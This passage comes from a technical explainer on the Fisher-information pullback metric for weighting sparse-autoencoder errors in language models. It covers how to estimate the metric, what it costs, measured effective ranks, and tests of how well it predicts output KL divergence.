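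The same reasoning doesn't apply to cross-entropy, where the target is the token that actually came next. The gradient with respect to the logits is then $p - q$, which is rarely zero, so a first-order term remains. This term can be positive or negative, and it averages to zero over tokens drawn from the model's own prediction. When Mudarisov and colleagues perturbed activations in real language models, the first-order term alone predicted the change in cross-entropy almost as well as the first- and second-order terms together, while the second-order term alone did much worse. $G$ can therefore be used to estimate output KL divergence, but not the change in loss on a particular token.

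### Where the idea comes from

The statistician C. R. Rao proposed in 1945 using Fisher information to define a distance between probability distributions. In 1998 Shun-ichi Amari applied this distance to neural networks in the natural gradient method, which measures the size of a training step by how much it changes the network's output distribution instead of how far it moves the weights.

Image-generation researchers later pulled distances back to a network's internal variables. A variational autoencoder produces an image from a short vector of latent variables, and people often compared images by the straight-line distance between their latent vectors. In *Latent Space Oddity*, Arvanitidis, Hansen and Hauberg (2017) argued that this distance is misleading, because two latent points on opposite sides of a class boundary can look close while two points in the same class look far apart.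 They measured distances with $J^\top J$, the pullback of squared error between images, plus a term for the generator's uncertainty. On handwritten digits, using this distance instead of straight-line distance raised the accuracy score of a simple clustering method from 78% to 94% for the digits 0, 1 and 2, and from 65% to 81% for 5, 6 and 9.

*The Riemannian Geometry of Deep Generative Models* (2017) reports surprisingly little curvature in variational autoencoders trained on photographs of faces and house numbers, so straight lines in the latent space were close to the shortest paths. But even in a flat latent space, a step in one direction can change the output ten times as much as a step of the same length in another.

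Squared error between outputs makes little sense when the output is a probability distribution over categories. Arvanitidis, González-Duque and colleagues (2021), in *Pulling back information geometry*, therefore replaced it with Fisher information on the generator's output distribution, which gives a matrix of the form $J^\top H J$. They also proved that this matrix equals the Fisher information with respect to the latent variables, as $G$ does.

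Park and colleagues applied this geometry to the softmax layer of language models and image–text models, using only the final activation. Wang and colleagues extended it to intermediate layers by adding the Jacobian of the layers that follow. In *Prompt Geometry*, Cavanagh, Hirst and colleagues (2026) pull the metric back to the embeddings of a prompt's tokens to measure how different two prompts are to the model.

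The same formula appears in a paper on SAEs, *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026). It describes a mismatch between the squared error that standard SAEs minimise and the pullback metric, which reflects how the activation affects the prediction. The researchers don't compute the metric, and their experiments concern a separate problem, how hard it is to approximate curved sets of activations with a linear dictionary.

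### Other ways to weight an error

Any matrix $M$ that measures movement of the final activation has a pullback, $J^\top M J$. Setting $M = H$ gives $G$. Setting $M$ to the identity gives $J^\top J$, which accounts for the later layers but weights all directions of movement in the final activation equally. Squared distance between logits corresponds to $M = W^\top W$, where $W$ is the unembedding matrix.

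Cavanagh and colleagues compare three measures of change in the token probabilities. The Euclidean measure is $\sum_i dp_i^2$, where $dp_i$ is the first-order change in the probability of token $i$. The angular measure is, for small changes, the squared angle between the old and new probability vectors. The Fisher measure is $\sum_i dp_i^2 / p_i$, which equals $e^\top G e$. Only the Fisher measure matches KL divergence for small changes. In their tests on prompts, it also tracked the real change in output best in all but one comparison.

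The two-token example shows how much these measures can differ. The table gives the squared length of one error at three starting predictions. The error moves the logits of A and B by 0.5 in opposite directions, which changes their difference by 1. The last row is the sum of the exact KL divergences for the error towards A and the error towards B, and $e^\top G e$ should approximate this sum.

| Measure of output movement | $p_A = 0.5$ | $p_A = 0.9$ | $p_A = 0.999$ |
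|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean, logits | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Euclidean, probabilities | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.000002 |
| Angular, probabilities | 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.000001 |
| Fisher | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.0010 |
| Exact KL, both signs added | 0.24 | 0.093 | 0.0011 |

A given change in logits produces the same logit distance however certain the model is, so this distance overstates the damage when one token has nearly all the probability. With a real vocabulary, it also weights tens of thousands of tokens the model would never produce as heavily as the few it might. Euclidean and angular measures on probabilities are instead nearly unaffected by changes to rare tokens, even when a token becomes several times more likely.

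A deeper argument for Fisher information is that, as Zaher and colleagues note, it is the only metric on probability distributions, up to a constant factor, that satisfies a certain invariance. Suppose, for example, that someone splits a token with probability $p$ into two interchangeable versions, each with probability $p/2$ in every context. The model's predictions contain the same information as before. The Fisher terms for the two versions still sum to $2 \times (dp/2)^2/(p/2) = dp^2/p$, but the Euclidean total falls from $dp^2$ to $dp^2/2$. Vocabularies are partly arbitrary, so a measure that depends on how they divide up text is a poor choice.

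Weightings based on variance use only the activations. Whitening, for example, amounts to measuring an error by $e^\top C^{-1} e$, where $C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations. If two networks produced the same activations at one layer but used them differently afterwards, whitening would give both the same weights, but $G$ would differ. Whitening also gives less weight to directions along which the activations vary more, and in GPT-2 these seem to be the more sensitive directions.

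Choosing $G$ also means choosing what to preserve. Deshpande's proof implies that no single ranking of reconstructions holds for every purpose. $G$ ranks them only by their effect on the next-token prediction, so it gives no weight to information that a researcher cares about but that doesn't affect that prediction.

### Why every activation has its own matrix

Both parts of $G$ change from token to token, and $H$ depends on the current prediction. In the table above, the Jacobian is the same in all three columns, but the Fisher-weighted squared error falls by a factor of 250 as the prediction becomes more certain. An SAE error after "The capital of France is" might therefore matter far less than the same error in the middle of an open-ended sentence.

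$J$ depends on the activation and on the text before it. Attention patterns, normalisation and units that switch on or off in the later layers all influence how much a small change in the activation affects the output. Because $G$ changes with $J$, no single rescaling of the activations makes squared error match this distance for every token.

One compromise is to average the Fisher matrix over many texts. Entesari and colleagues do this with texts the model has generated, using a separate matrix for each position in the output. They add steering vectors just before the unembedding matrix and prove that, for a response of fixed length, the gradient of the resulting penalty agrees with that of the full KL divergence to first order in the size of the steering vectors. However, if sensitivity varies a lot between texts, the average is a poor estimate of the sensitivity for any one text.

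Because $G$ changes from point to point, $G$ at $x$ may be very different from $G$ at $\hat{x}$ when the error is large. Cavanagh and colleagues consider using the matrix at $x$, averaging the lengths given by the matrices at the two points, or adding up the lengths of small steps along the straight line between them.

### Directions of zero length

The quantity $e^\top G e$ is zero for some nonzero vectors $e$, so two different activations can be at distance zero. Strictly speaking, $G$ therefore defines a seminorm rather than a true distance.

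Some directions disappear in the softmax. If only $k$ tokens have nonzero probability, the covariance matrix of their unembedding rows has rank at most $k - 1$. Park and colleagues give the example of a context where the model assigns probability only to words like "father" and "uncle". The range of the matrix then includes the direction from "father" to "uncle" but not the one from "father" to "mother". In practice every token has some probability, so the eigenvalues in the missing directions are tiny rather than zero.

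Later layers remove other directions. Layer normalisation, which gives each activation a standard mean and size before it enters a block, removes two: a uniform shift of all coordinates and a change in overall scale. Wang and colleagues point out that the residual stream also carries the activation around each block, so these directions survive to the next layer and the removals do not accumulate. Only the normalisation just before the unembedding matrix has no such bypass. Its removal of scale fits Gurnee's finding that changing an activation's length while keeping its direction caused almost no KL divergence.

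A third source appears when errors occur at many positions but only one prediction counts, because the errors can affect that prediction only through a single final activation. In GPT-2 small, the embeddings of a ten-token prompt have 7,680 coordinates in total and the final activation has 768, so at least 6,912 independent directions have no first-order effect on the next-token prediction.

A large error in a direction of zero length can still change the output, because the formula describes only very small errors. In the "father" and "uncle" context, a large enough push towards "mother" would make that token likely, and the matrix at that point would be different.

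### Errors that affect later predictions

The derivation so far covers one activation and one prediction. But in a transformer, attention carries information from the activation at position $s$ to later positions, so an error at $s$ can also change the predictions at positions $s+1$, $s+2$ and so on.

KL divergence makes these effects easy to combine. By the chain rule, the divergence between two distributions over whole continuations is the sum of the expected divergences at each token. For a fixed text, the corresponding matrix is

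$$G_s = \sum_{t \ge s} J_{t \leftarrow s}^\top\, H_t\, J_{t \leftarrow s},$$

where $J_{t \leftarrow s}$ says how the activation at position $s$ affects the final activation at position $t$, and $H_t$ comes from the prediction at $t$. Using only the term $t = s$ leaves out any information that the model stores at one position for later use. An activation at a person's name, for instance, may barely affect the next word but determine a pronoun twenty words later.

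A substitution test usually replaces the activations at every position, which adds interactions between the errors. The total predicted divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac12 \sum_t \Delta_t^\top H_t\, \Delta_t, \qquad \Delta_t = \sum_{s \le t} J_{t \leftarrow s}\, e_s.$$

Errors at different positions reinforce each other when they push a later prediction the same way and cancel when they push it in opposite ways. Summing $e_s^\top G_s e_s$ over positions misses both effects. SAE errors at neighbouring tokens may well be similar, so this sum could differ greatly from the distance computed over all positions jointly.

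Mudarisov and colleagues study the same structure by fixing one prediction and measuring how much of the total sensitivity belongs to each earlier position. A position's score is zero if no chain of attention connects it to the prediction, and low if the connection is weak. To test the scores, they skipped the updates of the lowest-scoring tokens within each layer. This did much less harm than skipping updates at random, and about as much as skipping the updates of tokens chosen by attention.

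### How uneven is the metric in real networks?

Replacing squared error with $G$ is worthwhile only if $G$ is far from a multiple of the identity matrix. Wang and colleagues measured how far it is at several layers of three language models. For GPT-2 Small, they computed the full matrix in 100 contexts per layer and summarised it in two ways.

Their first measure is the relative difference between $G$ and the closest multiple of the identity, in the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries). Their second is the effective rank, the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues after scaling them to sum to one. If $k$ directions were equally sensitive and the rest had no effect, the effective rank would be $k$. The table shows medians:

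| Model | Layer | Effective rank | Share of dimensions | Deviation from identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (768 dimensions) | 3 | 18.2 | 2.4% | 99.6% |
| | 6 | 28.6 | 3.7% | 99.4% |
| | 9 | 116.5 | 15.2% | 97.8% |
| | 11 | 131.0 | 17.1% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3-8B (4,096 dimensions) | 8 | 4.25 | 0.10% | – |
| | 16 | 5.63 | 0.14% | – |
| | 24 | 4.45 | 0.11% | – |
| Qwen3-8B (4,096 dimensions) | 6 | 3.15 | 0.08% | – |
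| | 18 | 4.54 | 0.11% | – |
| | 27 | 6.07 | 0.15% | – |

The deviation of over 97% is less extreme than it sounds. A matrix with 45 equally sensitive directions out of 768 would have a deviation of 97%, and one with half of its directions equally sensitive would have 71%. Cavanagh and colleagues quote the figure as a deviation in the spectral norm, in which it could never exceed 50%. That norm depends only on the largest eigenvalue of the difference. Effective rank is easier to interpret, though it varies a lot between contexts. At layer 11 of GPT-2 Small, it ranges from 52 to 154 across the middle half of contexts.

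In GPT-2 Small, the effective rank is lower in earlier layers. Each layer's matrix is the next layer's matrix with one more Jacobian on each side, $G^{(\ell)} = A_\ell^\top G^{(\ell+1)} A_\ell$, so if layers stretch small changes more in some directions than in others, this unevenness can build up toward the earlier layers. But one layer can also undo another's stretching, and in Llama the effective rank has no steady trend across layers.

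The figures for the two larger models are less certain. Computing the full matrix would have taken too much computation, so Wang and colleagues estimated its 50 leading directions and calculated the effective rank from those. This method caps the effective rank at 50, or 1.2% of the dimensions, however many weaker directions it leaves out. The medians are far below that cap, which suggests that a few directions do dominate. But because the effective rank of GPT-2 Small was calculated differently, the comparison doesn't show that larger models have a more concentrated metric.

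The choice of text probably lowered the ranks too. These contexts came from steering experiments on verb forms, and Wang and colleagues kept only positions where the model's three most likely tokens were all relevant verb forms with a combined probability of at least 0.7. When three tokens hold most of the probability, $H$ has only a few large eigenvalues. More open-ended text might give higher ranks.

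Mudarisov and colleagues measured the effective rank of the same kind of matrix in several language models on held-out web and encyclopedia text, using a formula that gives even more weight to the largest eigenvalues. The effective rank grew with depth but stayed far below the number of dimensions. At almost every layer, perturbing activations along the leading eigenvectors caused orders of magnitude more KL divergence than perturbing them by the same amount in the remaining directions.

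A rough calculation shows how misleading squared error can be. Suppose that at layer 3 of GPT-2 Small, the prediction is equally sensitive to 18 of the 768 directions and unaffected by the others. An isotropic error then has only 2.3% of its squared length in those 18 directions, and an error of the same length entirely within them does about 43 times as much damage. Gurnee's SAE errors did 2.2 to 4.5 times as much damage as isotropic ones in this model's residual stream. On these assumptions, most of a typical SAE error's squared length at that layer would still lie in directions that hardly affect the prediction.

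## How are these distances estimated, and what do they cost?

The matrix $G = J^\top H J$ has $d^2$ entries and differs at every activation, so researchers compute the full matrix only for small models. For larger models, they instead compute the length of one particular error, a noisy estimate from a few gradients, the most sensitive directions, or an average over many tokens.

### The full matrix

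Entesari and colleagues note that building $H$ from the unembedding rows takes on the order of $Vd^2$ operations, where $V$ is the vocabulary size. For GPT-2 Small, that is about 30 billion multiplications. For Llama-3-8B, with 4,096 dimensions and a vocabulary of more than 100,000 tokens, it is around 2 trillion, over 200 times the work of running the model on one token.

Computing the Jacobian $J$ takes $d$ passes through the later layers, one for each coordinate. In single precision, the finished matrix for one Llama activation would occupy 67 megabytes, so storing the matrices for an evaluation set of a million tokens would require 67 terabytes.

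Even for GPT-2 Small, Wang and colleagues used only the 5,000 most likely of the 50,257 tokens when computing $H$ in their steering runs.

### The length of one error

Scoring an SAE requires only the logit changes $\delta = WJe$, not the whole matrix $G$, because $e^\top G e$ is the variance of $\delta$ under the model's prediction. Forward-mode automatic differentiation computes $\delta$ in a single pass by calculating, alongside each number in the network, how fast that number changes as the activation moves in the direction $e$. The pass takes about twice as much compute as an ordinary one and gives $e^\top G e$ exactly. It can also include errors at every position at once, and the result then includes the interactions between them.

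Cavanagh and colleagues obtained all their distances this way. Their 1.5 million products for Qwen3-0.6B took about five GPU-hours on one NVIDIA A10G, or roughly 12 milliseconds each. The full Jacobian from a prompt to the logits would have had more than a billion entries.

Forward-mode differentiation doesn't work with some of the optimised attention and normalisation code that large models use. Wang and colleagues therefore used a finite difference on their 8-billion-parameter models. They moved the activation a tiny distance in each direction, ran the later layers both times, and divided the difference by the distance:

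$$Je \approx \frac{f(x + \varepsilon e) - f(x - \varepsilon e)}{2\varepsilon}, \qquad \varepsilon = 10^{-4}.$$

The estimate takes two ordinary forward passes. It needs careful arithmetic because shrinking an error by a factor of 10,000 shrinks its KL divergence by a factor of 100 million. A divergence of 0.1 nats becomes $10^{-9}$ nats, which is too small to distinguish from single-precision rounding errors. The change in the final activation remains measurable because it shrinks only by a factor of 10,000.

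Some methods need the vector $Ge$, not just the number $e^\top G e$. A forward step gives $Je$, a multiplication by $H$ follows, and a backward pass multiplies the result by $J^\top$. The middle step doesn't require building $H$. With $v = WJe$,

$$HJe = W^\top\big(p \odot v - p\,(p^\top v)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. This takes about $Vd$ operations instead of $Vd^2$.

### Gradients of sampled tokens

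A forward-mode pass gives the effect of one error on every token's probability. A backward pass gives the effect of every possible small error on one token's probability. If $g_y$ is the gradient of $\log p_y$ with respect to the activation, the definition of Fisher information gives

$$e^\top G e = \sum_y p_y\, (g_y^\top e)^2 .$$

Computing every term would take one backward pass per token in the vocabulary. A faster method is to draw one token at random from the model's predicted distribution and compute only its gradient, $g_y$. The squared product $(g_y^\top e)^2$ is then correct on average. A backward pass that skips the weight gradients takes about as much compute as a forward pass, and after that each new error $e$ requires only a dot product.

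A single draw can be far off, though. In the earlier two-token example, the model gives token A a probability of 0.9, and an error of 0.5 along coordinate 1 has a true value of $e^\top G e = 0.09$. The estimate is 0.01 if the draw is A, which is too small by a factor of nine, and 0.81 if the draw is B, which is too large by the same factor. Reducing the standard error to 10% of the true value for this one activation would take about 700 draws. The noise matters much less in an average over 100,000 tokens of text, which is what people usually want when they score an SAE.

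One backward pass can also cover effects on later predictions. The researcher draws a token from the model's prediction at every position, independently and without feeding it back into the text, and differentiates the sum of the log-probabilities. The gradient at position $s$ then sums the contributions of all predictions from $s$ onwards. Squaring it also produces products of contributions from different predictions, but these average to zero because the draws are independent and the gradient of $\log p_y$ averages to zero over each draw. The squared gradient therefore averages to the matrix $G_s$, which sums the effects on all these predictions.

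### The empirical Fisher

Many people use the gradient for the token that actually came next in the text, because ordinary training code already computes it. Averaging the outer product of this gradient with itself gives a matrix that machine-learning researchers call the empirical Fisher. Statisticians often use the same name for the Fisher information averaged over real inputs, with the outputs still drawn from the model.

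The name suggests an estimate of the Fisher information from samples, but Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, point out that it isn't one. The samples come from the data, while the definition requires samples from the model. Let $q$ be the real distribution of next tokens in a given context, and $p$ the model's prediction. The average over real tokens is then

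$$\sum_y q_y\, g_y g_y^\top = (WJ)^\top \Big[\mathrm{diag}(q) - qq^\top + (q-p)(q-p)^\top\Big] WJ .$$

Setting $q = p$ gives $G$. Otherwise the matrix differs from $G$ in two ways: it uses the spread of the real distribution instead of the model's, and it adds a term for the model's mistakes. In the two-token example, the true value stays at 0.09 whatever the text contains, but the empirical Fisher gives:

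| How often A really comes next | Empirical Fisher value of $e^\top G e$ |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.018 |
| 90% | 0.09 |
| 70% | 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.41 |

Errors look more harmful than they are when the model is overconfident, and less harmful when it is underconfident. Kunstner and colleagues show the same problem for least-squares regression, where the empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared residual. If a model fits its data perfectly, its empirical Fisher is zero, even though its predictions are still sensitive to changes in its parameters.

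The empirical Fisher matches the Fisher when the model can represent the true distribution and has seen enough data for its capacity. Good performance doesn't guarantee a match. In logistic regression examples, the empirical Fisher was a good approximation when the model's assumptions held and a poor one when they didn't, even though the models with wrong assumptions classified more accurately (at least 85%, against 73% for the model with correct ones). A language model probably comes fairly close to meeting the conditions on average when it is scored on text like its training data, but probably not when it has been fine-tuned for chat and is scored on web pages.

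Using a sampled token takes no more compute than using the real one, so there is little reason to accept this bias. Kunstner and colleagues suspect that people still use the real token because common software libraries don't make sampling convenient.

How much the choice matters in practice depends on the task. van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, compared several estimators inside a method that trains a network on one task after another and uses Fisher information to protect the weights that earlier tasks rely on. These are the results for a small image classifier on the CIFAR-10 dataset, over 30 runs:

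| Estimator | Accuracy | Training time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact, all examples | 84.9% | 972 |
| Exact, 500 examples | 84.6% | 668 |
| One sampled label per example | 83.8% | 817 |
| Real label (empirical Fisher) | 83.3% | 817 |
| Real labels, gradients summed over a batch before squaring | 83.4% | 667 |
| No Fisher term | 69.5% | 627 |

Every version recovered most of the benefit. The exact versions did best, but by less than two percentage points, and each figure had a standard error of about 0.7. On an easier dataset of handwritten digits, accuracy was nearly the same across versions. But the batched version needed a penalty weight orders of magnitude larger than the exact one, so absolute values from different estimators are not comparable.

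van de Ven recommends computing the Fisher information exactly on fewer examples instead of approximating it on many. That was cheap in these experiments because each task had only two classes. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the same sum would take 100,000 gradients per position. For a single known error, however, a forward-mode pass gives the exact sum, so the advice still applies there.

Summing gradients over a batch before squaring them is a common mistake with weights, because libraries return only the sum. This mistake is easier to avoid with activations, since each token has its own activation and a backward pass returns a separate gradient for each.

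### Sensitivity-weighted distortion

Applied to SAE errors, the empirical Fisher gives a very simple score. In a follow-up to the comparison of SAEs for two Pythia models, mongoobi (2026), in *Transport Geometry as a Testable Hypothesis*, defines sensitivity-weighted distortion as

$$\mathrm{SWD} = \mathbb{E}\big[(g^\top e)^2\big],$$

where $g$ is the gradient of the cross-entropy loss at the activation, $e$ is the reconstruction error, and the average runs over tokens. The product $g^\top e$ is the first-order change in the loss. Squaring it stops increases at some tokens from cancelling decreases at others.

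If the model's predictions matched the real distribution of next tokens, half the SWD would equal the average predicted KL divergence. Otherwise, the SWD has the biases of the empirical Fisher. Replacing the real next token with one sampled from the model's predictions would remove these biases without extra computation.

SWD means little for a single token because one gradient is a single direction, and an error at right angles to it scores zero even if it greatly changes the probabilities of other tokens. Averaging over many contexts helps because it includes many gradients. Users also need to check how their code scales the loss, because averaging the loss over 1,000 tokens shrinks each gradient by a factor of 1,000 and SWD by a factor of a million.

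mongoobi had not finished testing whether SWD predicts the loss better than explained variance does. The same post does report longer training runs for the Pythia SAEs with 8 active latents. The earlier disagreement between explained variance and loss disappeared by 50 million tokens, so undertraining had caused it.

### Diagonal, block and low-rank forms

A diagonal approximation keeps one weight per coordinate and drops the rest of the matrix, reducing storage from $d^2$ numbers to $d$. Averaging the squared entries of sampled gradients gives an estimate of these weights. The approximation ignores how parts of an error combine. In the two-token example, the errors $(0.5, -5)$ and $(0.5, 5)$ have true values of 0 and 0.36, because their parts cancel in the first and reinforce each other in the second. The diagonal approximation gives 0.18 for both.

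A diagonal approximation to the Fisher matrix of the logits, which mongoobi lists as a possible next step, has a similar problem. It would penalise adding the same number to every logit, even though that does not change the prediction.

Block forms keep the interactions within groups of coordinates and drop those between groups. One such form treats each token position separately, so it leaves out how errors at neighbouring positions can add up.

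Low-rank forms instead keep the most sensitive directions, whatever their orientation. To find these, Wang and colleagues multiply $G$ by 70 random vectors, which yields vectors that lie mostly along the sensitive directions. They convert the results into 70 perpendicular directions, multiply $G$ by each, and diagonalise the resulting $70 \times 70$ matrix to get 50 leading directions and their sensitivities.

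That makes 140 products with $G$, each taking two forward passes and one backward pass through the later layers. Wang and colleagues put the total at roughly 280 partial forward passes, which leaves out the 140 backward ones, so about 420 is more realistic. They make two further savings:

- They compute $H$ from only the 1,000 most likely tokens, rescaled so that their probabilities sum to one.
- They compute the Jacobian once at the starting activation and reuse it for all 30 steps of a steering run, updating only $H$ and the direction of the target concept. Recomputing the Jacobian at every step cost about 30 times as much and was less accurate, because each new random estimate added noise.

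With these shortcuts, 450 steering cases on Llama-3-8B took 10.8 GPU-hours, or about 1.4 minutes each. On GPT-2 Small, 600 cases took 31.4 GPU-hours, or about 3 minutes each, with the exact Jacobian recomputed at every step. The approximate method therefore took less GPU time per case, even on a model about 65 times larger.

The evidence that 50 directions are enough is partly circular, because the low effective ranks of the larger models come from those same 50 directions. In the later layers of GPT-2 Small, where the effective rank is above 100, 50 directions would miss a good deal. How much the low-rank approximation misses also depends on the SAE's error. An SAE trained on squared error might reconstruct the most sensitive directions well and concentrate its errors in the directions the approximation leaves out. The approximation would then make the SAE look better than it is.

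### One matrix for many tokens

Averaging $G$ over a large sample of text gives a single matrix $\bar{G}$. Sampled gradients work well here because the noise in their average shrinks as the sample grows. Scoring an error then takes about $d^2$ multiplications and doesn't require running the model.

The average matrix $\bar{G}$ loses the differences between contexts and also ignores any tendency for errors to be larger where the model is more sensitive. If $C$ is the covariance of mean-zero errors, $\mathrm{tr}(\bar{G}C)$ equals the average of $e^\top G e$ only when the errors are unrelated to the matrices at the same tokens. An SAE that reconstructs worst in contexts where the next token is uncertain would change the model's output more than this formula predicts.

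Entesari and colleagues estimate their averaged matrices from the first 16 or 32 responses the model generates, before any steering, and keep the matrices fixed. They prove bounds on the resulting error. One bound shows that the error vanishes as the steering vectors shrink, but it grows with $\sqrt{V}$ and with the cube of the unembedding matrix's largest singular value, so it is probably too loose to determine how small the vectors have to be.

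They also store the final activations from the first responses and average products that take only $Vd$ operations each, which avoids building the matrices. Building a matrix takes about as much computation as $d$ of these products, so it saves computation only if the matrix is used more than $d$ times. Their optimisation runs for 16 or 32 steps, while $d$ is 4,096 for Llama-3-8B.

Work on image generators offers a compromise between computing a matrix for each point and using one matrix for all points. In *Learning Directional Randers Geometry for Latent-Space Exploration*, Blanchard and Allassonnière (2026) did not have enough memory to compute shortest paths under a full pullback metric, so they computed the matrix at a limited set of reference points and interpolated between the inverses, giving nearby points more weight. Using this approach for language models would require nearby activations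 to have similar matrices, which is doubtful when the sensitivity also depends on the preceding text.

### Why not just run the model?

The main objection to all these methods is that the exact KL divergence is cheap. Once the original prediction is available, replacing one activation and running the later layers takes a single forward pass. The table compares the work per activation:

| Method | Passes through the later layers | Errors covered | Result |
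|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution test | 1 forward | One | Exact KL divergence |
| Forward-mode product | 1 forward-mode (about 2 forward) | One | Exact $e^\top G e$ |
| Finite difference | 2 forward | One | $e^\top G e$, apart from rounding |
| Sampled token | 1 backward | Any number | Right on average, very noisy |
| Actual next token | 1 backward | Any number | Biased, very noisy |
| Rank-50 decomposition | 280 forward, 140 backward | Any number | Omits weaker directions |
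| Full matrix | $d$ forward-mode | Any number | Exact $e^\top G e$ |

For a single error, the substitution test takes the least compute and is the only method that includes the effects of curvature. A finite difference amounts to two substitution tests with the error scaled down, so it takes twice as much compute and doesn't measure the effect of the full-size error.

Cavanagh and colleagues acknowledge that pullback distances don't save compute over exact divergences. Scoring one change to a prompt takes one, two or six forward-mode passes, depending on how many points along the path they use, while the exact answer takes one ordinary pass. The difference was larger across their whole dataset of 255,000 prompt pairs, where the exact divergences required one forward pass for each of the 10,200 prompts and the pullback distances required 1.5 million forward-mode passes. Cavanagh and colleagues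 justify the calculation by what it reveals about the geometry.

Anyone who only wants to know how much damage a finished SAE does should therefore run the model.

### Where the metric can save work

The compute comparison changes when one gradient or matrix can be reused for many errors, as in SAE training. The SAE's errors change at every step, so training directly on output KL divergence requires running the later layers forwards and backwards each time. The gradient $g$ depends only on the original activation, so it stays valid as the SAE changes. Researchers can compute it once, store it with the activation, and reuse it for every training step and every SAE in a comparison. This doubles the storage and adds one dot product per token to each step.

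Another case is ranking many possible errors at the same activation. If an SAE has 128 active latents, there are 128 ways to drop one and 8,128 ways to drop two. Testing them all by substitution would take 8,256 forward passes, about 20 times the compute needed for a rank-50 decomposition.

Cavanagh and colleagues suggest a larger version for prompts, using a single matrix to score every possible replacement of every token. For a nine-token prompt and Qwen3-0.6B's vocabulary, that is about 1.4 million replacements. Computing the Jacobian of the final activation would take 1,024 backward passes, one per coordinate. This reduction in computation is useful only if the matrix at the starting point ranks the candidates well, which is harder for large changes.

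The metric also helps find steering directions when there are no candidates to test. Steering requires a direction that changes one concept while disturbing the rest of the prediction as little as possible. Forward passes can test proposed directions, but they can't search 4,096 dimensions efficiently. With $G$ or a good approximation, solving a system of linear equations gives the best direction for small changes. Many eigenvalues of $G$ are close to zero, which makes the solution unstable, so Wang and colleagues add a small constant to each eigenvalue before solving the system.

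For Entesari and colleagues, the advantage of the quadratic form is its simpler gradient, which is the fixed matrix times the steering vector. The gradient of the KL divergence over a whole response includes a term that they would have to estimate from random samples, because changing one token changes the context for all later ones.

### Evidence from model compression

Researchers who compress language models face a similar problem and have tested weighted errors on much larger models. Quantization stores each weight with only a few bits, and the aim is to round the weights in the way that harms the model least. In *Neural Weight Compression for Language Models*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025) reject training on the full model's performance as impractical because every update would require running the whole model. They instead multiply each weight's squared error by the average square of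 its input, which is the corresponding diagonal entry of $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top]$. This accounts for how strongly a layer uses each weight but ignores what later layers do with the layer's output.

*Model-Preserving Adaptive Rounding* (2025) targets the KL divergence of the full model instead. For a layer with $m \times n$ weights, the matrix of second derivatives has $mn$ rows and columns, which makes it too large to compute directly. The paper's method, YAQA, approximates this matrix with a Kronecker product of two much smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. *GPTQ-2D* (Chen, Hoefler and Alistarh, 2026) gives a faster way to compute the same rounding, which cut the time to quantize the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 model on one GPU from 8.6 days to 1.6 hours.

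The quality of the approximation matters most when the errors are large. *KronQ* (2026) compares two estimates of these smaller matrices with everything else held fixed, and scores the compressed models by perplexity, the exponential of cross-entropy (lower is better). With 2-bit weights, YAQA's estimate gave lower perplexity than the other on Llama-2-7B (9.1 against 10.2) but higher perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B (16.9 against 14.3). With 3 or 4 bits, the two estimates gave perplexities within 0.1 of each other. Estimating YAQA's matrices from a general web dataset instead of text like the test set raised the 2-bit perplexity on Llama-3.1-8B from 16.9 to 22.0.

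Compression has a big advantage over scoring SAEs because a layer's weights are the same for every token. The sensitivity averaged over text is therefore exactly the right quantity, and it has to be computed only once per layer. With an SAE, both the error and the sensitivity change from token to token.

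## How well do these distances predict the change in output?

For a small enough error, the output KL divergence is half the Fisher-weighted squared error. But the SAE errors in the Gemma and Pythia examples above were roughly 40% to 60% as long as the activations, which may be too large for the formula to hold. Only experiments can show whether it does, and the largest experiment so far used changes to prompts instead of SAE errors.

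### A test on reworded prompts

Cavanagh and colleagues started with 200 short messages to a fictional bank's chatbot, such as "someone stole my card can you shut it down". They made 50 variants of each message by replacing one token with another that had a similar embedding. Each message and its variants form 1,275 pairs, or 255,000 pairs in total for each of the two models, Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 Small. For every pair, they computed several distances between the embeddings of the two prompts. They also computed the symmetric KL divergence (the average of the KL divergences in the two directions) between the model's next-token distributions for the two prompts.

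The table shows the rank correlation between each distance and this divergence, averaged over the 200 families. A value of 1 means the distance ranks a family's pairs in the same order as the divergence, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated. "One end" uses the matrix at one of the two prompts, "both ends" averages the lengths from the matrices at both prompts, and "path" adds up local lengths along the straight line between the prompts.

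| Distance | Qwen3: one end | Both ends | Path | GPT-2: one end | Both ends | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Pullback, Euclidean on probabilities | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.86 |
| Pullback, angular on probabilities | 0.36 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Pullback, Fisher | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.91 |

All three pullback distances did much better than Euclidean distance. The Fisher version was only slightly better than the other two, and on GPT-2 the angular version beat it when averaged over both ends. Most of the improvement therefore came from the Jacobian, which all three share. The test may understate Fisher's advantage, because the three measures differ most when some predictions are much more certain than others, and prompts that differ by one or two words probably lead to similarly certain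 predictions.

The path correlations are the most impressive, but they aren't really predictions. Adding up local lengths along the line gives the total distance the model's prediction travels as one prompt turns into the other. This total has to agree with the divergence between the two ends unless the prediction takes a winding route. The calculation also requires running the model on both prompts, which is enough to get the exact divergence. Cavanagh and colleagues used five steps for the main results. Using ten steps on 40 of the Qwen3 families raised the correlation from 0.83 to 0.87.

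For scoring SAEs, the matrix at one end matters most, because it is the only version that researchers could compute once and reuse for many errors. Even the correlation of 0.40 may be too optimistic. It covers pairs with many different starting prompts, so some of it could reflect differences in how sensitive those prompts are. Cavanagh and colleagues also fixed the starting point at the original message and ranked its 50 variants, which is closer to comparing several SAE errors at one activation:

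| | Qwen3-0.6B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|
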